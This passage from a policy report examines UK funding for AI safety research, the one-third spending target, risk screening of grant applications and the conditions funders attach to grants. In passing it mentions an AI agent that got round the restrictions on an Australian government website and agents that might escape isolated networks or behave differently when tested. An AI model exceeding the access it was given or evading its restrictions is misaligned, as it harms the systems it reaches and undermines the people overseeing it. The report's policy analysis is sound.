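Including all of Safeguarded AI, even the part that ARIA spent before 2026, would add only two or three percentage points.

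A broad definition also counts research that makes AI more explainable, reliable or open to human control. UKRI has six priorities for AI and doesn't publish how much each will get, so a broad share needs an assumption. Suppose it divides the money equally. The priority on responsible AI then gets £264 million. The priority on technology development gets the same, and two of the five technologies it names, explainable AI and systems that keep a human involved, could count as safety. Two fifths of £264 million is about £106 million, so the broad share is

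(360 + 264 + 106) ÷ (1,584 + 360) ≈ 38%.

The real division is almost certainly unequal, so the 38% is not a finding. But the choice of definition alone doubled the share by reclassifying £370 million, which is more than AISI's entire budget for the period.

The autumn Budget gives a similar result with no assumptions about UKRI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade body techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in a package of just over £700 million, or 59%. The £415 million includes medical countermeasures against disease, a programme of AI cyber defences and a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in national infrastructure. These may all be worth having, but they mostly use AI to protect the country. The only large item for research on the safety of AI itself is AISI's £120 million, which is 17% of the package. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists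 £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents, but this is not a research programme.

UKRI could remove much of this confusion at little cost by asking each applicant what serious harm the work would make less likely, asking reviewers whether they believe the answer, and publishing the total funding for the projects that pass. If a project is half about safety, half of its funding could count. The figures would be rough but better than what exists now.

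### Should a third go to safety?

The best-known target is for major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues proposed it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in the journal Science in 2024. Bengio and Hinton did much of the early work on the neural networks behind modern AI. The group criticises companies and governments for spending vast sums on making AI more powerful and far less on making it safe, and cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

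A third of UKRI's £1,584 million is £528 million, or about £132 million a year. UKRI's published budget does not show whether it is anywhere near that. On the assumptions above, it would be spending about £370 million, which leaves a gap of about £160 million. If only money with a clear safety purpose counts, UKRI has published no figure. If the government includes AISI and uses the broad definition, Britain has already passed a third without changing any grants. That definition would be consistent with the paper, whose list of research problems includes interpretability and robustness.

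Researchers may not be able to make good use of £132 million a year. Even if every grant were £1 million, the most the Alignment Project allows, the funder would need to find 132 good projects annually. AISI has roughly 100 staff and can pay most of them up to £145,000 a year, The Indian Express reported, and some have turned down packages worth millions of dollars to work there. At AISI's top rate, £132 million would pay more than 900 salaries. There are probably not 900 capable people available, so a funder that had to spend all the money would end up paying for weak work.

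But the supply of researchers depends partly on funding. People in neighbouring fields such as computer security, statistics and formal verification can move into safety research if they expect the money to last, and some of the money can buy computer time instead of people. UKRI's rising AI budget would help, since a third of it grows from about £81 million in 2026/27 to £175 million in 2029/30. A doctoral student who starts now will finish around 2030, so the shortage of researchers is a good reason to raise safety spending gradually, but not to keep it low indefinitely.

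A more awkward problem is that safety research can make AI more powerful. The standard example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. ARIA's tools could have the same effect. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. He sees this as a benefit because those models would be better at proving that software is secure. He may well be right, but the models would probably also be better at other things.

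Safety research with commercial uses can still be worth funding, and a funder that refused all of it would have little left to fund. But public money spent on it can add much less safety than the amount suggests, because companies may want the work done anyway. A funder can favour work that companies have little reason to pay for themselves, such as independent tests of their products, or studies of whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Applicants should have to explain why the public needs to pay for work that companies would want anyway.

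Economists would object to any fixed share, because the best division depends on what the next pound would achieve, not on how much money safety has already received. For example, if a rule had required Dalrymple to spend ARIA's £18 million on training AI systems, he would have had to either fund a team he didn't think worth selecting or miss his target. A third may also be too little if current safety techniques are as limited as AISI has warned. The argument for spending more on safety gives no reason to choose a third over a quarter or a half.

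Funders can't measure marginal value with much confidence either, and without a target they tend to give money to whoever lobbies hardest, which will rarely be the people worried about catastrophe. The most sensible version of the proposal is therefore a minimum for safety spending across the whole AI budget, not for each funding call, averaged over several years and with a published and fairly narrow definition. ARIA could have met such a minimum while cancelling its award, because it moved the money to other work in the same programme. Public budgets already allow some of this flexibility. DSIT planned to move research funding between years and reallocate it when a programme underspent, and the departments that took over its work could do the same with safety money that nobody had yet found a good use for.

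### What an accounting officer can refuse

Spending badly to meet a target would also conflict with the Treasury's rules. *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook, sets four tests that an accounting officer must apply. Regularity means the spending has legal authority and follows the Treasury's rules. Propriety means it meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects, including on conflicts of interest. Value for money means it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing, for the public sector as a whole. Feasibility means the body can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time.

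Suppose a minister wants £40 million of safety grants awarded by the end of March, but reviewers think only £15 million of the proposals are any good. Spending the other £25 million would fail on value for money, and perhaps on feasibility. The department's accounting officer should say so, and must not go ahead unless the minister gives a written direction. The officer must then carry out the decision, but the minister takes responsibility for it. The direction goes to the Treasury and the National Audit Office, and the department normally publishes it, which exposes the minister to scrutiny in Parliament.

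At a separate body such as UKRI or ARIA, the accounting officer would first object to the board. If the board insisted, the officer would ask for a written instruction and alert the sponsoring department, so that the department could intervene. The accounting officer does not have a veto in either case, but the procedure makes it embarrassing to overrule the officer, so ministers and boards often prefer to change the plan.

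The tests are less good at identifying dangerous projects, because none of them directly covers whether a project could hurt people. Harm to the public should count under value for money, since the Treasury's guidance on appraisal includes costs to society as well as to the government. But an accounting officer has little evidence for weighing a project's likely benefits against a very small chance of catastrophe, and could easily approve a project that a biosecurity expert would stop.

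Under the handbook, spending that is novel, contentious or likely to have repercussions elsewhere in the public sector needs the Treasury's consent, however small the sum. A £500,000 grant to train a biology model on data about dangerous viruses would arguably be novel and contentious, though officials don't usually read the rule with such projects in mind. The Treasury could tell funders in writing that it considers these projects covered. This would bring cheap, dangerous projects to senior officials' attention without a new law, although the Treasury would then need to consult an expert on viruses.

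### Credits from the companies under test

Propriety is the hardest of the four tests for the AI Biosecurity Lab to meet. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit organisation that will detect threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. On top of the state's £100 million, OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Companies could therefore supply two thirds of the lab's resources.

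The lab has good reasons to accept. No disinterested supplier offers a model of this quality, and £100 million of public money would not go far if the lab had to pay full price for everything. Its first projects concern disease, not the testing of AI companies' products. If the credits help it spot one serious outbreak a few weeks earlier, the deal will have greatly benefited the public.

However, the lab will also study biological risks that AI makes worse. Suppose its scientists find that a model from one of the two companies gives dangerous help to someone trying to grow a virus. Publishing the finding would damage a company that supports their work. They might publish anyway, but even without a threat from the company, they might spend another month checking, choose a gentler title, or study a different company's model next time. Ministers who receive a harsh report from AISI on either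 company will also know that another government project relies on that company's generosity.

The credits also give their donors a commercial advantage. Scientists who can use one model for free but have to pay for a rival's will naturally build everything around the free one. When the credits run out, the lab's software, records and staff habits will fit two suppliers, and it will have to pay whatever they charge or start again. The headline value may also overstate what the companies are giving up, because it presumably reflects what customers pay for the models, which may cost considerably less to run.

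AISI's record offers some reassurance that a public body can criticise companies it depends on for access. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express, and it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. But AISI has no power to demand access, receives no information about how the companies train their models, and keeps much of its research private. Outsiders can't know whether it has softened or withheld other criticisms.

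Individuals can also have conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, although the company's value has since risen enormously. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who now leads international affairs at Anthropic, welcomed the lab on the company's behalf. There is no evidence that he influenced the agreement, but the public would find it easier to believe he didn't if the government published its terms. The Cabinet Office's announcement includes no rules on conflicts of interest and leaves the details of the lab's scientific advisory committee for later.

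Those terms matter more than the size of the gift. They should fix how long the credits last and how much notice a company must give before withdrawing access. A company should get a short period to fix a dangerous flaw before the lab publishes, but no right to approve the results or delay them further. The staff who negotiate with the companies shouldn't supervise the scientists who report on the dangers of those companies' models. AISI or another outside body should check any finding that a donor's model is safe.

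The lab also needs some money that the donors don't control. Replacing all the company support at its stated value would cost up to £200 million, twice the state's contribution, so complete independence is unrealistic. But the lab could use public funds from the start to pay for work that has to continue whatever happens, such as watching for outbreaks. It could reserve another part of its budget for buying access to rival models and running freely downloadable ones on public computers. Scientists could then repeat their most important results on a model whose maker had not donated to the lab.

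## Deciding which projects need extra safeguards

A funder has to sort applications by risk quickly, before it pays anyone, because it may have hundreds of them and few people can recognise a dangerous AI project. A historian who uses a public grant to train a model that reads medieval handwriting, for example, needs little beyond a lawful source of images. A security review would waste her time and, more importantly, the reviewers' time.

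University ethics committees already identify some projects that need extra safeguards, but they exist mainly to protect the people who take part in research, for example by checking that participants gave consent. A computer scientist who builds an agent to find flaws in software may never have to go before a committee, because the work has no human participants.

A sensible scheme would have three tiers. Most projects would be in the bottom tier and get only ordinary ethics review. Projects in the middle tier would also get a short review from someone who understands the hazard and has no stake in the application. Projects that could seriously harm people outside the laboratory would be in the top tier and go to a panel that could demand changes or refuse funding.

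### What should move a project up

The obvious criterion is how capable the system will be. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent belongs in the top tier of safeguards, regardless of its intended use. But applicants have to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, and can easily overestimate or underestimate them. Some rules use the amount of training computation instead, which leaves out small specialised models and projects that build on a model someone else has trained.

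Autonomy matters because it gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake. A chemist has to read a chatbot's suggested experiment before anything happens, but an agent that controls laboratory robots overnight may have run the experiment forty times by morning. A system with no autonomy can still be dangerous if, for example, it suggests more poisonous versions of a toxin, because a malicious user could act on the suggestions.

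The funder should also find out what the system can reach, such as the internet, laboratory equipment or an account for ordering materials. This is easier to check than capability, because someone has to set up each connection. However, an application describes only the access the researchers plan to allow. The agent that got round the restrictions on an Australian government website had more access than anyone had given it.

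Training data is also fairly easy to check. Researchers know whether they plan to train on measurements of how mutations affect a dangerous virus, and a reviewer can look up the dataset. But the project may start from a model that was already trained on such data, or the model may combine information from individually harmless papers into a dangerous method.

Plans for release also affect whether a project needs extra safeguards, because a release can't be undone. A project with no plans to publish may still need them, since its work could be stolen or the team could change its mind after the grant ends.

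Any of these features could put a project in the middle tier, but none should be enough to put it in the top tier. An agent with internet access might only book meeting rooms, and a model trained on virus data might only predict how many hospital beds a city will need. The reviewer should try to describe how the project could lead to serious harm, including who would be hurt and what else would have to go wrong. If a knowledgeable person can describe this in a few plausible steps, the project belongs in the top tier.

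### How Horizon Europe does it

Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, first fill in a table of yes-or-no questions under nine headings, including human participants, personal data, animals and artificial intelligence. Anyone who answers yes to a question must write a self-assessment, identifying the foreseeable ethical problems and explaining how the team will deal with them.

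Suppose a team wants to build a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to operate on first. Under the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), the team must explain how doctors will keep meaningful control of the decision, how it will prevent bias and how patients will learn that an AI system is involved. It may also need a detailed risk assessment covering development, use and the period afterwards. If the team can't identify the risks yet, it must describe how it will detect and address them later.

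According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), two ethics experts read each shortlisted proposal in full, along with its self-assessment, unless a preliminary check finds that it raises no ethical issues. If the experts find only ordinary issues, they flag them and leave the team responsible for following the law, though they can require an independent ethics adviser or a check during the project.

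A proposal that raises serious or complex issues gets a full assessment by at least four outside experts. According to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), these experts can clear the proposal, attach requirements to it or ask for more information. They can't reject it on ethical grounds without a second assessment. They also decide whether the project needs checks once it is running.

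FFG, Austria's research promotion agency, said in October 2023 that 57% of eligible proposals raised some ethical issue, while about 90% of signed projects had a clear ethics opinion. A yes in the ethics table is therefore a poor sign of danger, since a project that asks volunteers to fill in a questionnaire can produce one. Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, experts turned the issues they found into contractual requirements, but now they do this only in serious or complex cases.

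The AI question is even less useful for identifying projects that need extra safeguards. Horizon Europe's *Ethics Issues table* (2026) has only one question on AI, about whether the activity involves developing, deploying or using it. Applicants who answer yes must then consider human rights and values in their self-assessment. Soon almost every laboratory will have to answer yes, so identifying the projects that need extra safeguards will depend almost entirely on what applicants write in that self-assessment.

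The Commission's 2021 guidance has more searching questions about discrimination, influence over human decisions and harm to society from "plausible alternative uses". But its AI checklist doesn't mention agents that act outside their limits. If criminals, terrorists or weapons makers could use the results, the proposal goes to a separate security screening.

British funders should copy one feature of the procedure. According to Karatzas (2022), the scientific reviewers must judge whether a proposed AI system is technically robust, including its resistance to attack and its general safety, and the ethics experts take that judgement into account. A computer scientist on the panel will probably notice if an agent's restrictions are easy to evade, which an ethicist may miss.

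### Rules for dangerous biology

The United States has tried two ways of deciding which biological research is too risky. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy on dual-use biological research. The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* quotes the definition: research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security.

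The policy had two categories. Category 1 covered experiments on listed pathogens and toxins that could, for example, make an agent more harmful or harder to treat. Category 2 covered work likely to make a pathogen with pandemic potential spread more easily or cause worse disease. For both, the lead scientist had to identify the research as covered, a committee at the institution had to confirm this, and the funding agency had to approve a plan for reducing the risks. The government department also had to review Category 2 projects before they received any money.

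The policy was less strict about computational models. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee models that could directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new toxin, regardless of who funded the work.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also overrode that policy, which officials were to replace or revise by September 2025, according to Harvard Medical School. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House released the new policy on 28 July 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy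 on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the list with a judgement about consequences. It names seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it evade detection. Research that could have serious consequences for society gets no federal money if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so. If the outcome is only a realistic possibility, the research may go ahead after an independent review. The policy also bars funding for work in countries of concern and requires a separate check for some other foreign projects.

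A scientist applying for a grant must first state in writing whether the work falls under the definitions, and the university must certify the application under penalty of law. If the work might fall under them, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is still interested, the same group writes a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to stay within the rules. A single national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency decides. During the project, the university committee reviews it at least once a year. If the work turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

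The policy's weak point is purely computational research, which it doesn't prohibit, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the organism. The White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

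This makes some sense, because a design can't infect anyone until someone makes the organism. But a file is much easier to copy than a virus. If a laboratory posts a design tool online, the person who makes the organism may be someone who has never applied for a federal grant.

Much of the new system had not been built when the policy came out. The government gave itself until 18 October 2026 to set up the national review body, until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions and until 16 January 2027 to write the new terms into grants. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review arrangements exist. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that stopping all such research would still take a new statute, because the policy works mainly through federal funding.

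Britain has a much lighter arrangement. In 2005 the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, published a joint position on the misuse of bioscience. They agreed to ask applicants to consider whether anyone could misuse their research, tell referees to look out for possible misuse, and give their committees guidance on handling any concerns. They preferred to rely on existing law and scientists' sense of responsibility rather than new controls.

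The arrangement costs very little and puts the question to the people who know most about the experiment, but it depends heavily on them recognising a danger and admitting it. Both councils are now part of UKRI, but EPSRC, which funds the two new AI laboratories, was not a party to the statement. It could adopt the same question now, adding a few words about cyber attacks and AI agents.

### ARIA's AI scientists

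In October 2025 ARIA invited proposals for projects using "AI scientists", systems that come up with a hypothesis, design and run experiments to test it, and interpret the results. It offered up to £500,000 for up to nine months. Applicants needed a system that already worked, and ARIA wanted it to work with a physical laboratory, even if people carried out parts of the experiments. Every suitable proposal therefore had autonomy and access to a laboratory, two of the features that should move a project up a tier.

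ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) asked for a two-page proposal and gave four selection criteria: the system's capability and degree of automation, the ambition and suitability of the research problem, what ARIA could learn from the project, and cost. None concerned safety or misuse. Automation "without human intervention" counted in a proposal's favour, so an applicant who added a human check before each risky step might have scored lower. Applicants had to explain what people would do and what the AI would do, but mainly so that ARIA could tell how much the AI had achieved. ARIA planned to visit each project once for the same reason.

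Ethics came up once, when an applicant asked ARIA whether a project using anonymised medical images needed separate ethical review. ARIA replied that it would generally not expect this, but could require more approvals or safeguards from successful applicants once it had details of the data. Its published answers to applicants' questions do not mention dangerous pathogens, toxic chemicals or what should happen if an AI scientist proposed an unsafe experiment.

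ARIA may have asked about these things on its application portal or in its checks on the winners before they signed. Its chief technology officer, Antony Rowstron, told Decoding Science that a funder can "insist on human oversight where it matters" and that ARIA was thinking hard about ethics and governance (*On AI Scientists with ARIA’s Antony Rowstron and Aayush Chadha*). Laboratories also have their own safety rules, which apply whether a person or a machine designs the experiment. The AI systems already existed, so refusing to fund the projects would not have made them disappear.

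Even so, the call was a good opportunity to ask. According to ARIA's *AI in Science*, it drew 245 applications, ARIA's largest response to any call, and ARIA doubled the budget to £6 million to support 12 projects. The timetable allowed two weeks between the deadline and the decisions, which is very little time to check 245 proposals for hidden dangers.

The winning projects listed in ARIA's *AI Scientist* would need different levels of scrutiny. One team will look for better quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays, and another will study why batteries wear out. Ordinary laboratory safety is probably enough for these. AminoAnalytica's project uses an autonomous AI scientist to design tests for pathogens. A reviewer should find out which pathogens, and whether the laboratory needs live samples or only harmless fragments. Cultivarium's project is a "self-improving" AI scientist for delivering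 DNA. A reviewer should ask which organisms will receive the DNA, what the system can change about itself and who approves the changes. Both projects could be safe, and a competent applicant could answer these questions in a page.

### What a screen would catch

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a quick screen of the 245 applications might achieve. Suppose that 5 are of real concern, and that the screen catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 240. It then flags

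0.80 × 5 + 0.05 × 240 = 4 + 12 = 16 projects.

Reviewers look closely at 16 projects, of which 4 are of concern, and miss 1. The table shows what happens if either rate changes.

| Projects of concern caught | Other projects wrongly flagged | Projects reviewers see | Of concern | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 80% | 1% | about 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 80% | 10% | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 5% | 15 | 3 | 2 |
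| 100% | 5% | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 53 | 5 | 0 |

Harmless projects are much more common than dangerous ones, so the false alarm rate determines almost all of the reviewers' workload. It does not affect how many dangerous projects the screen misses. Even with a fairly accurate screen, about three quarters of flagged projects are harmless, so the funder should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, not as an accusation. Reviewers also need to guard against boredom, because after a dozen harmless projects it is tempting to approve the next one without checking it properly.

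In practice the two rates tend to rise together, since a stricter screener catches more dangerous projects and flags more harmless ones. Suppose catching all five means wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. Reviewers then have 37 more projects to read. If each review takes two people one day, at £600 per person, the extra cost is about £44,000, less than 1% of ARIA's £6 million. Finding the reviewers would be harder than paying them, because ARIA would need 11 qualified people instead of 4 to finish 53 reviews in the ten working days it had allowed.

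Horizon Europe avoids much of this work by screening only the shortlist. ARIA could have examined only the 12 projects it wanted to fund, in more depth. If it had picked those 12 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five would have been about 22%. The real chance would probably be higher, because ARIA was choosing the most capable and autonomous systems. But screening only the shortlist means that nobody examines dangerous proposals rejected for other reasons, and applicants can take those to another funder.

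### Lists or judgement

A list of named hazards is easy to use. Under category 1 of the 2024 American policy, a scientist could quickly check whether her virus was on the list, and a colleague at another university would get the same answer. But a list can't include a pathogen that someone engineers next month. AI changes even faster. ARIA described the work proposed in applications to its call as "almost unimaginable just a year ago", so a list of risky AI projects written a year earlier would probably have left out many of them.

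Judging projects by what they could do solves this problem, but the threshold for extra safeguards can be vague. The 2026 American policy covers outcomes that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". One university committee might take this to mean a 1% chance and another 10%, so they could treat identical experiments differently. Cautious institutions may also abandon useful work. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

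Companies that make DNA to order have had a similar difficulty. Under a new American standard, they were expected from 13 October 2026 to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not just those that resemble something on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared eleven days before that date. Without it, firms will either refuse harmless orders or guess which sequences are dangerous.

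A funder can keep a list of projects that go to the middle tier automatically, such as those that train models on data about dangerous pathogens, build tools for breaking into computers, or let an agent run a laboratory unsupervised. The list would be a minimum, so applicants would also have to declare anything comparably dangerous that it left out. To keep its reviewers consistent, the funder could publish short, anonymised accounts of past decisions. It should revise the list at least twice a year. The American policy requires a review only every four years, which would be far too slow for AI.

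### Who should do the judging

Applicants understand their own projects best, but they also want funding. In Horizon 2020 proposals that received conditional ethical clearance, experts identified about twice as many ethical issues as the applicants did. Most of the applicants probably overlooked issues rather than hid them. People who work with a hazard every day tend to stop noticing it, and a biologist may not know which parts of her data would be useful to an attacker.

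Independent screeners have less reason than applicants to play down a danger, but they see only what the applicant has written, which in ARIA's call was two pages. They also need the applicant's answers to direct questions, because a vague description such as "automated biological discovery" could cover almost anything.

Under the American policy, the national review body may audit up to 25% of applicants' "no" answers each year, chosen at random. In the illustrative case above, the screen leaves 229 projects unflagged, one of them dangerous. Auditing a quarter of them would mean reading 57 more proposals for a one-in-four chance of finding the dangerous one. This is an inefficient way to catch dangerous projects, but over several years it would give the funder some idea of how often the screen misses them, which nobody can learn by looking only at the flagged projects.

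Audits also discourage lying, especially if the penalty is severe. Under the American policy, a scientist who deliberately gives a false answer can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. But the same penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognise and report a danger that nobody had anticipated. A British funder should adopt the penalty for lying and concealment but promise not to use it against researchers who make an honest mistake and report it as soon as they realise. Otherwise, a scientist who discovers mid-project that her work is more dangerous than she thought will have good reason to keep quiet.

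## Attaching conditions to grants and computer time

When reviewers decide that a project needs extra safeguards, the funder usually makes them a condition of the grant. The recipient accepts this duty with the money, and the funder can enforce it. Since no British law on AI applies while a model is in training, a grant condition may be the only AI safety rule that a university laboratory has to follow before it releases anything.

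A funder can impose or enforce safeguards at four points in a grant. Suppose a team wants to build an agent that finds flaws in software. Before the award, the funder can refuse to sign until the team has an isolated network to run the agent on. During the work, it can require the team to report any attempt by the agent to leave that network. Before paying the next instalment, it can review the first year's work. If the team does not comply, the funder can stop paying or demand its money back. Grants of computer time work the same way but are easier to cut off, because the machine's operator can stop a program in seconds.

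### UKRI's standard terms

UKRI's *Standard terms and conditions of grant* apply to research grants and fellowships from all seven of its research councils, and several of the terms would help manage the risks of a dangerous AI project. Before starting, the university must get any ethical approval the work needs, check its partners, and put in place the security measures it has agreed with UKRI. During the work, it must have risk management procedures for both the project and the institution, and a cybersecurity policy. UKRI can ask to see all of these. If the university breaks the terms, UKRI can suspend the grant, end it or recover the money.

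UKRI can also change the standard terms at any time, and the new version normally applies at once to every existing grant. For example, it could require every team using AI agents to report escapes, including teams that already hold grants, without waiting for Parliament.

So far it hasn't used this power for AI, and none of the standard terms mentions AI. The omission matters most when something changes or goes wrong. A university needs prior approval for a substantive change to an experiment on animals or people that might affect the experiment's ethics. It must also consult UKRI about significant changes that may affect the project's progress or delivery. A team that decided halfway through its grant to give its AI agent access to the open internet could easily persuade itself that neither rule applied.

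The reporting duties have the same gap. A university must tell UKRI immediately about a serious workplace accident, as soon as it learns of any alleged fraud, and within a month of opening a formal investigation into research misconduct. If its AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, but nobody was injured and no researcher was accused of misconduct, it's unclear whether any of these duties would apply. UKRI can also inspect records only to check that the university spent the money properly, though UKRI staff can visit the team and ask for updates.

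UKRI's terms on security are much more detailed. They are based on its trusted research and innovation programme, which is meant to keep international collaboration as open as possible and as secure as necessary. Universities must check partners before working with them, and again if anything changes the level of risk. They must comply with export controls, sanctions, the National Security and Investment Act, and the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets some foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. UKRI will suspend a grant immediately if it finds a breach of these laws. It applies the same trusted research principles to awards of computer time.

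These rules mainly concern who might obtain the research. A team with no foreign partners and no exports could comply with all of them and still build something dangerous.

The Cabinet Office also maintains a government grants standard for departments and the public bodies they sponsor. Its ten minimum requirements include naming a senior official responsible for each grant, writing a business case, assessing the risk of fraud and reviewing the grant every year. These are sound rules for handling money, but a department could follow all of them and still fund a reckless experiment. The named official and the annual review would help with safety only if someone asked the official to consider it and made it part of the review.

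### The safety institute's own agreement

AISI funds research on the dangers of AI, and its template for government-funded grants under the Alignment Project gives officials tight control. DSIT published the template as *The Alignment Project* when AISI was still part of the department. Officials review each grant and receive a report on it every month. They pay in instalments, and only after the recipient has done the work and paid for it. The recipient can't change the funded work, and must immediately report anything that threatens it or could damage the reputation of the project or the department.

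Officials can demand a plan for fixing problems. They can also suspend payments, reduce the grant, end it or reclaim what they have paid, but they must first give the recipient a reasonable chance to fix any problem that can be fixed. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. A funder is in a much stronger position if it has paid only for finished work and learns of a problem within a month rather than from an annual report.

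However, the template contains no duty specific to AI safety. It covers bribery, fraud, export controls, tax avoidance and the use of the government's logo. The list of defaults for which a recipient can lose its grant includes breaking the branding rules but not letting an experimental agent escape, though officials could probably treat an escape as bringing the department into disrepute. The list probably needs changing. In a margin note still visible beside it in the published version, one official asks another whether it does.

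The template leaves blank the annexes that describe the work and how officials will measure it, so AISI's staff may well write safety duties into individual agreements. That would be sensible, because a mathematician proving theorems about alignment doesn't need the same rules as a team training deceptive models, but it relies on each grant manager remembering to add them. The template also applies only to projects that the government itself funds, and the programme's other funders may use different terms.

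### The Fundamental AI Research Lab

The competition that produced the two university laboratories is an example of how the government attaches conditions to funding for more powerful AI rather than safer AI. In UKRI's call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, EPSRC offered a single winner an 18-month research grant with a full economic cost of up to £7.5 million, including the university's overheads. EPSRC would pay 80% of that, up to £6 million, and add up to £1.9 million over six years for at least ten doctoral students. If the lab passed a stage gate, it would get up to £32 million more for another five years. The award also included 3 million GPU-hours for the first 18 months, and the call guaranteed 2 million a year.

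Applications closed on 31 March 2026, interviews took place in mid-April, and the grant was due to start on 1 May. About six months after starting, the lab has to submit a full proposal for the next five years, and a panel of experts will interview its leaders. EPSRC aims to confirm the result by early February 2027, and the second grant is due to start in May 2027. On this timetable, the first grant runs until the end of October 2027, so a lab that failed would still have about nine months of funding after the decision. This is good design, because a panel is more likely to refuse a proposal if refusing doesn't immediately put thirty people out of work.

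In June, EPSRC chose two winners instead of one, University College London's SOFAIR Lab and Oxford's BOLD Lab, and raised the maximum total funding from £40 million to £60 million, according to UKRI. Each lab first receives about £8 million. The remaining £44 million or so, 73% of the total, depends on the stage gate, which gives EPSRC a great deal of influence over what the labs do next.

It used very little of that influence on safety when it chose them. Applicants had 500 words to discuss ethics and responsible research. They had to identify unintended harms, "such as research misuse or accidental harm", and explain how they would manage them throughout the project. An applicant who saw no ethical issues could say so and explain why. There were extra questions for projects involving animals, human participants or genetically modified organisms, but none about AI, although the whole competition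 was about AI.

Ethics was one of eight assessment criteria and was in the lowest of three tiers, with the justification of costs. The two primary criteria were the applicants' vision, for which they had four pages, and the quality of the team, for which they had 2,000 words. Applicants also had to provide a risk management plan, but EPSRC intended it to address the risk of falling behind schedule.

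A winning lab must embed the principles of responsible innovation and trusted research in all its activities, and consider bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate". It must also commit to making its data, code and implementation as open as possible. EPSRC gave no test for deciding when openness would be unwise, so a lab could follow both instructions and still not know what to do with a model that turned out to be dangerous.

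The call sets out regular monitoring of each lab, but it doesn't give any of the people doing the monitoring the task of looking for danger. EPSRC joins each lab's leadership board, and its officials meet the lab at least monthly until the stage gate. An independent advisory board with members from industry, academia and government meets every quarter. The lab sends updates every six months and a report every year, covering progress, outputs and money. EPSRC left some further conditions to be confirmed at the point of award, so the labs may have accepted safety duties that don't appear in the call.

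Each lab must employ someone responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion, and include the cost in its budget. EPSRC could require a safety lead in the same way, so that safety would be part of somebody's job description at each lab.

### The balloon that never flew

EPSRC has used a stage gate to control controversial research before. In 2010 it and two other research councils began funding SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a £1.6 million project on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. The researchers wanted to test the delivery equipment by tethering a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pumping water up a hose to it. The test would have released only a small amount of water, and people objected mainly because of what it might lead to.

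The councils wouldn't let the test go ahead until an independent panel had reviewed it against five criteria, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten describe in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). The team had to show that it had identified the risks and made them acceptable, and that the test complied with regulations. It had to explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to the public. It had to describe the technology's possible uses and effects, and arrange to review them as knowledge improved. Finally, it needed ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

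In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on risk and regulation but wanted more work on the other three. The councils postponed the test that autumn, while environmental groups campaigned to have it cancelled. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called off the test. He cited the lack of agreed rules for geoengineering experiments and a patent application that one of the investigators and an outside adviser had filed for similar equipment before the project began. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

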